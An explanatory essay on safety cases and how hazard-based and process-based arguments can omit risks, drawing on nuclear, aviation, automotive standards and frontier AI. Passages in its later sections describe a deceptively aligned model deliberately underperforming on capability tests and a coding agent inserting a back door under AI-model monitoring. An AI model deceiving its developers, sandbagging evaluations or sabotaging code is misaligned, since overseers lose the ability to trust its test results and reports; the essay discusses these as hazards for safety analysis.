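# Does the structure of a safety argument hide or reveal risks?

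## What a safety argument is and how it is divided

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push a company to assess the safety of its own system as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of safety cases to that objection. Aviation, railways and defence now use them, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies for their most capable models.

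No single test shows that a nuclear plant or an AI model is safe. A safety case therefore has to break that claim into smaller ones that someone can check, which is called decomposition. The writer can divide the claim by possible causes of harm, by the steps people took to build the system, or by the properties the system is supposed to have. Each choice draws the reader's attention to some questions and omits others.

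### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is what the author offers to support a claim, such as test results, inspection reports or operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety cases have a tree shape because, as Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) described in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, evidence at one level can itself be a claim, with its own argument and evidence underneath.

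A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, though everyday speech uses the two words interchangeably. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. The paper defines a risk analysis as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence.

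The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide by British safety engineers, gives a small example of a safety argument for an industrial press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate. The claims below it cover particular hazards. One is that the makers have done enough to stop the plunger trapping the operator's hands, and the other is that they have done enough to stop the drive machinery trapping the operator's hands or upper body. The claim about the drive machinery is supported by two more specific claims, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and that the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. The first of these rests on an inspection report.

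Engineers usually draw such trees in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name and links them with a small set of standard argument steps. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, calls claims "goals" and references to evidence "solutions", and adds symbols for strategies, context, assumptions and justifications.

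A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of the tree. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly, as a photograph of the press running without its cage would. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as would a discovery that the inspector never visited the factory. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if the inspector did good work on a different model of press, the report may be accurate and still fail to support the claim.

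### Three strategies

In *Safety Justification Frameworks* (2012), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues described three strategies they had found in common use for justifying the safety of software that controls nuclear plants.

The rule-based strategy offers evidence that the developers followed accepted standards and a well-structured process. It works well in stable fields, where long experience gives reason to think that good practice produces safe systems, but it may contain no direct evidence of how the particular system behaves. The goal-based strategy is meant to supply that evidence by showing that the system has the behaviour, property or reliability its users need. In the risk-informed strategy, the developers start from what could go wrong and argue that they have dealt with each hazard and reduced the remaining vulnerabilities to an acceptable level.

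The rule-based strategy can be more plainly called process-based, the goal-based one property-based, and the risk-informed one hazard-based. These names also avoid confusion, because every claim in GSN is a "goal", whatever strategy it belongs to.

Real safety cases mix the three strategies. In the press example, one strand is about trapped hands and another is a claim of compliance with British work-equipment regulations and an international standard. Bishop and colleagues planned a mainly property-based framework, with the other strategies supporting it. Suppose the claim is that a control system's written specification is adequate to keep some condition true in the plant. The process-based part can be based on a rigorous method for writing specifications, typically with no reference to the condition. The property-based part has to show, perhaps with a model of the plant, that a system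 built to the specification would maintain the condition. The hazard-based part has to show that such a system would not do something else dangerous.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether process evidence can support a safety case alone. Buhl and colleagues say it cannot, because they define a safety case as being about outcomes, and "we tested it with the best techniques" is a statement about process. Bishop and colleagues give it a more modest role, as a reason to trust the other evidence, for instance by showing that engineers ran the tests properly and on the right subsystem. That seems the better way to put it, because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which version of the software it came from.

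*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers an alternative to the three-way division. It sorts claims by whether they assert safety outright, assert it under constraints, or base it on the system's capabilities, and it lists argument types separately. Those categories describe the logical form of a claim. The older division is more useful for finding omissions because it describes what the author went through one by one when drawing the tree.

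### The claim that nothing is missing

True sub-claims are not enough to establish their parent claim. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) in *Assurance 2.0*, any argument that works through a list of components or hazards also needs evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes" over the items, meaning that if it holds for each item, it holds for the whole. Writers very often leave unstated the completeness claim, which is that the parts together cover everything in the whole.

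Bishop and colleagues give an example of how easily this happens. They split the claim that a control system is adequate to guarantee a condition in the plant into two claims, that the specification is adequate and that the software implements it correctly. Both can be true and the condition can still fail because a circuit board burns out. They say they left hardware out to keep the example simple, but the two claims would look just as complete if they hadn't said so.

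The missing piece may be a claim about how the items on the list fit together. Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical claim that detecting a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and taking the AI system offline takes at most seven days from when the attack appears. Three sub-claims support it, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown protocol. The seven-day limit follows only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so they add a side-claim that there is no delay in between. Stating this side-claim lets a reviewer question whether it is true.

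Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in the tree to follow strictly from what lies beneath it, with side-claims added until it does. Where an author cannot manage that yet, they suggest inserting an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder. This is the main argument that structure reveals risk, but notation alone does not make anyone look for gaps. In one of its illustrations, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group attaches the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified" to a hazard-based strategy, and it defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In another illustration, nearly the same sentence appears as a goal, which needs support like any other. Both are correct GSN, so the author's choice of symbol determines whether the most important premise in the argument needs evidence.

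A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on that premise. Call H₁ to Hₙ the events in which harm arrives by the routes that the n branches describe, and call R, the remainder, the event in which it arrives by a route no branch covers. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(Hₙ) + P(R).

This holds because any harm must come by at least one of these routes. Adding the probabilities can overcount when two routes lead to harm at once, but it cannot undercount, whether or not the routes are independent.

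Suppose a safety case has ten branches, and the analysts have shown that each contributes a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm per year. The branches add up to 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the remainder, which is the chance of harm from anything the tree leaves out, is 1 in 1,000, ten times the total for the branches. The true chance of harm is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1.1 in 1,000, so eliminating the risk from all ten branches would reduce it by less than a tenth.

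Kaplan and Garrick proposed a way to estimate the remainder. Critics had attacked the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, on the ground that the list of things that can go wrong is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and suggested adding a category called "other" to the list, with its own probability. The fact that nothing in this category has happened so far is evidence about that probability, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how far to lower the estimate in response. For example, someone who starts out treating every annual probability as equally likely, and then sees n years without such an event, should put the chance for the next year at 1/(n + 2). After a thousand reactor-years, that is about 1 in 1,000. A system with no operating record provides no such evidence, so the estimate remains whatever the analyst assumed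 at the start.

They also argued that incompleteness cannot count against nuclear power in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They are right that every analysis leaves out some risk, but the amount can differ. By their own method, an unfamiliar technology should usually get a larger "other" category than one with decades of service.

This sum differs from a similar one about confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the doubt in a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its sub-claims, and Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment with just seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. These figures measure how sure one should be of the claims in the tree, so a completeness claim that nobody wrote down adds nothing to the total doubt, however doubtful it is.

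### Four ways to lose a risk

The simplest way for a safety argument to hide a risk is to leave it off the list of hazards. All three hazards in the press example involve somebody getting trapped. The example omits electric shock and metal fragments flying out of the machine. This isn't a flaw, since the example only illustrates a notation, but a reader can go over it several times before noticing. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, warns that omissions are harder to identify than faults in the argument presented. Its own sample argument concludes that a system is acceptably safe because its makers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated "all identified hazards", so that conclusion depends on how well they identified the hazards.

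An author can also list a risk but misjudge it. In the cyberattack example, the evidence for the shutdown protocol is a successful test, and Barrett and colleagues add the defeater that staff may not follow the protocol under pressure. If the author underestimates that risk, the probability on that branch is too low. The tree helps here because critics can see the branch and challenge it.

Some risks come from combinations of events that the argument treats in separate branches. For example, tampering with the cage might halt the press, as it should, but leave the plunger halfway down. The operator might then reach in to free the workpiece, and someone might restart the machine. The engineer responsible for the drive machinery provided a working halt, and the engineer responsible for the plunger assumed normal operation. Each branch is sound, but nobody is responsible for the combination.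 In the inequality, this harm belongs to the remainder, even though both of its elements appear in the tree. ASEMS Online advises authors to document interactions between systems, for example by arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration, but this can only cover interactions that somebody has thought of.

Finally, the wording of the top claim can exclude a risk before the decomposition begins. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI system in which unacceptable risk means at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Under a literal reading, a system that caused a disaster with 900 deaths every year would pass. The sketch is only an illustration, and a narrow claim can be honest if its readers remember how narrow it is. But Feakins and colleagues point out that such thresholds don't fit well with the ordinary idea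 of a hazard. If developers have given a system the wrong goal, does that become a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides? Barrett and colleagues note a similar limit in their own cyberattack fragment, which counts only monetary harm. Adding branches can't fix this, because the inequality covers only what the top claim counts as harm.

The three structures are easiest to compare on a single system, in this case an AI agent that writes code and merges it into a software company's main codebase. The company wants to argue that the agent is safe enough for this work, and it can divide the argument by hazard, by process or by property.

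## Arguing hazard by hazard

When a company argues hazard by hazard, its engineers first define the system, list the ways it could cause harm, and decide what to do about each one. They then write the argument as a tree, with most of the work already done. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) works through the example of a train door controller, which is simpler than a coding agent and shows the steps well.

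### From the list to the argument

The engineers first define the system, which here is the equipment that opens and closes a single door unit when passengers or the conductor request it. A definition like this already leaves out hazards such as the gap between the train and the platform, which is someone else's responsibility.

Next they identify hazards, such as the train departing with its doors open or a door staying shut in an emergency. People find this step harder than it sounds. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes an exercise about a level crossing in which most participants first named the collision of a train and a road vehicle as a hazard. The collision is the accident, and the hazard is whatever lets a vehicle onto the crossing, or keeps it there, at the wrong time. Engineers can still act on the hazard.

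Engineers record each hazard in a hazard log, a running list that includes its assessed risk, status and controls. They rate the severity and likelihood of the harm, then look for controls that eliminate the hazard or, if that isn't possible, reduce its likelihood or severity. For example, Gleirscher and Carlan trace an open-door departure to a broken optical encoder combined with faulty infrared sensors, so the designers fit more robust sensors. The finished argument has a claim for each hazard, with evidence that the designers wrote a suitable requirement, implemented it and checked the result.

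Some risk remains afterwards, and somebody has to accept it. The usual British test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the risk's owner may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. They offer this test as a way round a problem with risk ratings: if the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. But if the severity is infinite, no further effort would be grossly disproportionate either, so the owner can never stop. Somebody has to choose a finite severity or a tolerable probability, and the safety case should state who chose it and why.

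Working through one hazard at a time can also hide how a fix for one hazard worsens another. A stronger lock makes a train less likely to depart with a door open, but it may make it harder to get out in an emergency. The train door list includes both hazards, so an engineer can notice the conflict. If the list left out the emergency, the stronger lock would seem only to improve safety.

### How the search shapes the list

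A hazard gets a claim of its own only if somebody finds it, and what people find depends on how they look.

In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts list the known ways each component can fail and trace the effects upwards. Pumfrey applies this to the speed sensor in a car. If the sensor sends no signal, the car's computer takes the speed to be zero, and an electronic gearbox may then select too low a gear and lock the wheels. The method finds hazards of this kind easily, but it does worse when every component behaves as its makers expect. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on its legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut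 the engines 40 metres above the surface. Because no component had failed, an analyst listing component failures could easily have missed this hazard.

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the mid-1960s. About six people, including designers, operators and an independent expert, go through a plant pipe by pipe. For each property of the flow, such as pressure or temperature, they apply a set of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than and reverse. "More pressure" might lead them to consider a valve closed while the pump is running, which exposes the pipe to the pump's full force. The guide words help less with automatic controls, where the flaw may be a missing instruction. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports that a HAZOP of a fertilizer plant led to 436 actions but did not identify the need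 to close a gas supply valve when one unit shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

How a HAZOP team keeps its records also affects what a reviewer can learn. Pumfrey describes an older style, in which teams recorded only the dangerous deviations, and a newer one, in which they record every deviation they discussed and why they dismissed the harmless ones. When a deviation is missing from an older-style record, a reviewer can't tell from the record whether the team ruled it out or never considered it.

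Zonal hazard analysis examines which parts of an aircraft are physically close to each other. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) describes how inspectors remove panels and look into each compartment, preferably before anyone has cleaned the aircraft, because residue shows where fluids leak. In one case, they found a fuel pipe joint close to a hot air valve whose surface was probably hot enough to ignite leaking fuel. An engineer studying the fuel system would see only a possible leak, and one studying the air system would see only a valve at its normal temperature, so neither would have a reason to list fire as a hazard. An inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found shortcomings in this kind of analysis.

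Analysts who ignore location can also get their numbers badly wrong, because they often multiply probabilities as if failures were independent. Pumfrey gives the example of a hydraulic leak that disables a control surface on a wing and also damages the nearby sensor that reports its position. Suppose each loss happens on 1 flight in 10,000. If they are independent, both happen on 1 flight in 100 million. If one in ten of the hydraulic failures also ruins the sensor, both happen on about 1 flight in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Zonal analysis is weak on components that produce wrong outputs, because inspecting a compartment doesn't reveal those errors. Jones and Wilson think it is probably not feasible to predict how a set of modern integrated avionics will fail.

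System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or applying it for the wrong duration. Finally, they look for reasons any of these might happen. These steps would lead analysts fairly directly to the scenario behind an accident that Leveson and Thomas describe. Software stopped pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, until the wheels indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, the software kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end.

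STPA can miss a harm that nobody names at the start, because everything else in the analysis has to connect to a named loss. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, demonstrates the method on an AI agent working inside an AI company and lists six losses, all to the company itself: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and operational capacity. If the agent injured a stranger, the injury would count only as a fine or bad publicity. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security, so the narrow list is a limit of the demonstration. But if analysts forgot someone who could be harmed, the later steps would not reveal the omission.

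Convenience also affects which hazards are listed. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten for the whole system, because a long list is hard to review and makes omissions harder to spot. This can work if each entry is broad enough to cover many causes, such as "aircraft come too close together". Pumfrey acknowledges that engineers choose hazards partly because they can describe them concisely, give someone responsibility for them and divide the work into manageable tasks. A danger that no department is responsible for is hard to fit into such a list.

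Using several methods helps, and Jones and Wilson say that no single method will find everything. Gleirscher and Carlan build an argument from failure modes and effects analysis, STPA, and fault trees (which work backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes behind it). But for simplicity they leave out failures with a common cause, which include the fuel leak near the hot valve.

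AI developers seem to be at an earlier stage. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic, and think the field is well placed to keep hazard logs because developers already publish test results and reports on their models' risks. These publications could supply many entries, but they don't show how developers searched for hazards, so a reviewer can't tell which questions they forgot to ask.

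### Identified hazards and all hazards

Even if every identified hazard is under control, we can conclude that all hazards are under control only if the list is complete, which is the completeness claim again.

The claim about identified hazards also gets easier to prove as the list of hazards gets shorter. If an author deletes the most difficult entry, the claim needs less evidence, and if the list is empty, the claim is trivially true. A team that searches hard for hazards therefore makes its claim harder to support than if it had stopped early.

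Limiting a claim to "identified" hazards is honest. Gleirscher and Carlan say only that their categories cover a large subclass of "identifiable and important hazards", and it is hard to see how anyone could promise much more. The problem arises when the top claim drops this qualification, so that claims about identified hazards are used to support a claim that the system is acceptably safe. An author can avoid this either by keeping the word "identified" in the top claim or by giving reasons to think the list of hazards is nearly complete.

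### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it keeps hazards from causing harm. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting those claims. When writers mix the two, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and the result can be so long that weaknesses are easy to overlook.

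The two arguments connect at marked places called assurance claim points, one for each step of reasoning, item of evidence and piece of background information, such as the hazard list. At each point the author has to show that the assertion has grounds, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are tolerable. For a stress test, for example, the author would explain why this kind of test suits the claim and whether the testers followed the procedure.

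An assurance claim point seems well suited to the claim that the hazard list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues first show a conventional diagram in which completeness is again an assumption with no supporting argument. In their revised diagram, the hazard list has its own assurance claim point, so a reviewer who finds no argument there knows what is missing. An author could supply that argument by stating which methods the analysts used, who took part, and how many new hazards they found when they tried a different method. Jones and Wilson suggest using zonal analysis in this way to check whether an aircraft's hazard log is complete.

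The worked example is less encouraging. It is an insulin pump with five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. Hawkins and colleagues write only two sentences about whether this list is complete, one claiming that it is and one warning that an omission might invalidate the safety claim. They then examine the pump's design document in detail, considering whether a word processor might have corrupted it, whether somebody might have supplied the wrong version, and whether patients might alter their pumps. A burn from an overheating battery is not among the five hazards, and none of this detail would help anyone identify it. They did need an illustration, though, and the design document may have been the easiest choice.

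The same thing could easily happen in a real safety case. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may be impractical to argue for every assertion in a large safety case, and they would give priority to assertions behind the most significant arguments for risk reduction. A missing hazard has no argument for risk reduction, so it gives nobody a reason to prioritise the hazard list. Requiring an author to show that all the important gaps in knowledge are on record also leads to a regress, because that is another completeness claim.

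The separation exposes the gap if authors have to argue for the hazard list and reviewers read that argument. If either condition fails, the main argument gets shorter and neater, but the doubt about the list ends up in a document that few people open. Hawkins and colleagues report that early use led to clearer and smaller safety arguments, but they don't report whether reviewers noticed more missing hazards, which is what matters here. Requiring authors to argue for the hazard list would be an easy improvement.

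### Two hazards for a frontier model

Feakins and colleagues apply the hazard-based structure to a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. The argument's top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath this goal are two hazardous events. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing other aims. The second is the model having chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, which could help someone make a weapon. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and after deployment, using published research as evidence.

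Dividing the controls by time stops an author from relying entirely on tests just before release. For weapons, the developers can start by filtering the training data, although there is too much of it to remove every relevant passage. They can then use human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add a further stage of training to catch requests that still succeed. Feakins and colleagues mention that training on human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The owner of the risk may decide to accept this. However, sycophancy belongs to neither of the two events and would usually fall well short of a catastrophe, so the diagram has no branch for this new hazard, even though one of the controls can create it.

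The two events are, in the paper's words, "two of many", so the diagram is not a finished safety case. As drawn, though, it has branches for only two catastrophes, while its goal concerns all of them. Neither branch would cover a model that helped criminals shut down a power grid, for example. The diagram also omits theft of the model, which could undermine both branches because they rely on safeguards that the company applies in deployment, and a thief could run the model without them.

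An argument organized by hazard can also miss interactions between its branches. Suppose the evidence about weapons includes tests of what the model knows. A deceptively aligned model might do badly on those tests on purpose. The deception hazard would then undermine the evidence on the weapons branch, and an author who deals with hazards one at a time has no step for noticing this. The notation that Feakins and colleagues use includes assurance claim points, where an author could record such a doubt, but somebody would have to think of it first.

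### A hazard log for the coding agent

The software company can now write a log for its coding agent. The methods must be adapted, since the agent has no pipes or compartments. A guide word such as "more" can apply to the flow of code changes. Instead of asking what sits next to what, the company can ask which systems share passwords or machines. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Hazard | How the company found it | Severity | Likelihood before controls | Controls | Remaining risk |
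|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The security scanner goes offline and code merges unchecked | Component failure | High | Medium | Block all merges while the scanner is down | Low |
| The agent submits more changes than engineers can read | Guide word "more" | Medium | High | Daily limit on merges | Low |
| The agent's test environment shares a password with the customer database | Zonal analysis, adapted | High | Low | Separate passwords, backups | Low |
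| An engineer approves a harmful change because the agent's summary misdescribes it | Control loops | High | Medium | Engineers read the code itself for logins and payments | Medium |
| The agent deliberately inserts a back door | Expert workshop | High | Unknown | A second AI model checks every change, and engineers review a sample | Medium; the head of engineering accepts it |

This is a reasonable start. Each row could support a claim with evidence, such as a record showing that merging stopped when someone switched the scanner off. The "unknown" in the last row is useful because it lets a reviewer see where the company is relying on judgement.

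Suppose the agent does good work for two years. Every change is correct and an engineer approves each one, but the engineers write less and less of the code and lose track of how it fits together. Then the supplier withdraws the model. A fault the engineers would once have fixed in an hour stops the payment system for a week, and shops that depend on it can't take money. No scanner failed, nobody exceeded the daily limit and no summary was misleading. Each row describes something an engineer could have identified as wrong at the time, but this harm built up over thousands of correct changes.

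The same loss of understanding also weakens several controls at once. Engineers who no longer know the code are worse at spotting a misleading summary or a back door, so the risks in those two rows rise together even though the company rated them separately. The company could easily add a sixth row for the loss of understanding, with a control such as having engineers regularly repair the system without the agent's help. But until someone thought of it or the payments stopped, the company could truthfully claim to have dealt with all identified hazards.

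## Arguing from the process that was followed

A developer can also argue that its system is safe because of how it was built and managed. A standard sets out the steps, such as writing a specification, reviewing it and testing the software against it, and the developer keeps records to show that it followed them. If earlier systems built to the same standard have been safe, the developer infers that this one is safe too.

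An argument from process only works if the new system resembles the ones that the standard's writers had in mind. Suppose a standard for tanks, written with steel in mind, specifies how to weld and inspect them, and thousands of steel tanks built to it have held. That record is good evidence about the next steel tank, but much weaker evidence about a carbon fibre tank, which can crack in places where a weld inspector has no reason to look. The developer may never have to defend the resemblance, because the standard is for tanks and the new system is a tank.

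### Why software standards prescribe steps

Process arguments are common for software because testing can't establish the failure rates that regulators want. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate from tests and industry databases, whereas software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. Software also often does a job that no earlier system did, so past experience is a poor guide. Statistical testing before release can generally show a rate of about one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The target for the most critical aircraft software is one per billion hours, and the paper cites an estimate that testing for this would take 114,155 years.

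That figure is a billion hours converted into years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century, and even a billion hours of testing would leave some doubt. If a program fails at random at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A program that fails twice as often as the target allows would have about a 14% chance of running for a billion hours without failing.

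Safety standards prescribe steps for developers to follow. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has four integrity levels, each matched to a range of failure rates, but developers meet a level for software by working with the required rigour. In the aviation standard DO-178B, the level determines how many objectives developers must meet and how independent the checks must be. DO-178B states that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

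Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a good development process and the failure rate a safety function needs. They cite the safety engineer John McDermid, who tentatively concluded that the evidence does not support the assumption that software developed to stricter levels fails less often. If that's right, a high level is evidence of how carefully the developers worked, but not much evidence of how often their software will fail.

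### What the records can show

Process evidence is more useful for questions about the organisation. Testing a valve can't show that the person who will maintain it is untrained, or that its maintenance schedule was copied from a different valve. Engineers usually analyse a machine by dividing it into components and working out how their failures combine. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, report that this approach has not worked well for organisations. Assessors commonly compare the organisation with a model of good practice instead, which is a process argument.

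Process records also help a reader decide whether to believe the other evidence. Bishop and colleagues made this point about testing the right subsystem. Habli and colleagues agree that a rigorous process makes test results and mathematical proofs more trustworthy, though it can't guarantee that the software is reliable. In 2026, outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case objected to relying on product tests alone.

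Another advantage is that the developer has less choice over what to report. If a standard requires a test report for every requirement, an auditor can notice a missing one without knowing anything about the hazards, whereas a hazard missing from a hazard log leaves no visible gap. Buhl and colleagues count developers' freedom to choose the methods that best suit their system as a benefit of safety cases. But the same freedom lets developers leave out an awkward result, and Conlin and colleagues found that many safety reports were written to present a favourable picture of the site. Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

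Prescriptive standards still leave developers some discretion. The developer's own hazard analysis often determines which integrity level applies, so a developer who underestimates a hazard also has fewer steps to follow.

### Complying without addressing the danger

The main weakness, as in the nuclear example from Bishop and colleagues, is that the process evidence typically doesn't refer to the condition that the system must maintain. A standard might require the team to write the specification using an appropriate method, cover subjects such as response times and interfaces, and have it independently verified. If the specification sets the reactor's shutdown temperature 50 degrees too high, a reviewer who knows the plant might notice. But if nobody does, the team can still produce every record that the standard requires.

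Following some rules is stronger evidence of safety because those rules concern the design. Bishop and colleagues mention the principles that systems of different importance should be separate and that no single failure should disable a safety function. These rules can limit the damage from a failure even if nobody foresaw its cause, whereas a hazard list only helps with hazards that somebody thought of. A requirement to hold a design review gives no such protection unless the reviewers find something.

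Conlin and colleagues saw the same weakness at industrial sites such as refineries and chemical plants. Most safety reports described the company's safety management system (its procedures and responsibilities for safety) without showing that it was designed to manage the site's hazards. Often the company had adapted the system from an international standard, and the implied argument was that the system must therefore be good.

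Conlin and colleagues analyse this with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a "warrant" explains how the facts support the claim. The reports gave facts about the management system and claimed that the site was safe, but lacked a warrant explaining why this system suited these hazards. Conlin and colleagues partly blame the regulations, which generally required a demonstration for technical measures but only a description of much else. The risk assessments in the reports also tended to start too late to question basic choices, such as a refinery's use of hydrofluoric acid when there were alternatives.

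### A car that works as designed

A process argument can also exclude a whole class of dangers through its scope, as in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems and requires a safety case. *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) sets out the argument that all compliant systems share, which the standard leaves implicit.

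Engineers first list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause. They rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. These ratings determine an integrity level. The engineers then write a safety goal for each event, design measures to meet it, and turn these measures into hardware and software requirements. At every stage, the standard prescribes which documents to produce and how, with more rigour at higher integrity levels. The argument's main claims are therefore about hazards, but they are supported by a lot of evidence about the process.

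Because the outline is the same for every system, a company can fill it in without explaining much about its own car. Birch and colleagues give an example of the kind of explanation that can be left out. In their example, an electric car might accelerate by itself while moving slowly among pedestrians. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second. They explain that this goal is enough because, below this limit, the driver can stop before hitting anyone.

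Once the company writes that answer down, a reviewer can test it. An unwanted acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared would meet the goal however long it lasted. After two seconds, the car would be going 10 km/h faster than the driver intended and would have travelled an extra 2.8 metres. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether a driver would brake soon enough in a crowd, and the company could run trials to find out. Reviewers would not think to ask this if they saw only a record that one person had written a safety goal and another had approved it.

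Birch and colleagues say that companies usually didn't document this reasoning. Early assessments under the standard relied on documents and processes alone, and assessors had to search through paperwork and interview engineers to find out why the design was supposed to be safe. The safety cases they had seen mostly still focused on process, and the worst were bulky documents that did little more than restate the standard.

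ISO 26262 covers only hazards that malfunctions cause, and better reasoning would not widen that scope. An emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard on a motorway, even though the camera meets its specification and the software runs as written. Because nothing has malfunctioned, the company's ISO 26262 argument could be complete and correct without addressing this hazard.

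ISO (2022) responded to this problem with a second standard, ISO 21448, which uses the road sign as one of its examples. ISO 21448 says in its introduction that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. That assumption is a completeness claim, and because it is part of the standard's scope, someone writing an individual safety case is unlikely to question it.

ISO 21448 covers harm from "functional insufficiencies", where the specification has a gap or the technology isn't good enough for the job. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, including foreseeable misuse such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city. They also consider misuse that makes dangerous behaviour harder to control, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising an automated system. They evaluate known scenarios and then, under a separate clause, the remaining risk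 from unknown ones, which comes close to requiring an estimate of that risk. Developers can set a target, such as a number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour. Like software testing, this can only rule out failures common enough to show up in the time available.

The two standards together cover much more than either does alone, but risks at the boundary between them can still be missed. ISO 21448 excludes faults, cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a function, and refers developers to another standard for attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses. If somebody puts up a fake sign to make cars brake, it isn't obvious which team should deal with it. The car has no fault and nobody has broken into its computers, but the sign is a deliberate attack. If a company gives each standard to a different department, both could easily overlook this kind of attack.

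ISO 21448 is also less prescriptive than a pure process standard. According to *The Safety of Autonomy*, standards of this kind generally set goals and identify assessment methods only in broad terms. This makes sense for a new technology, because nobody yet has enough experience to say which steps work. It also gives developers more choice over evidence than a prescriptive standard would.

### Standards and explicit arguments compared

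Few studies have compared the two approaches directly. In *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid described how to build an explicit safety argument for an aircraft's wheel-brake software, and then how to gain confidence in the same software by following prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that developers who follow a prescriptive standard still need an argument explaining how their evidence supports the claim that the software is safe.

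This demonstration is useful but weak evidence about which approach works better. It covers a single system, and the researchers applied both approaches themselves. Three of them had already advocated explicit arguments in 2010. A stronger test would give the same flawed software to separate teams of reviewers, assign each team one approach, and count the flaws each team found.

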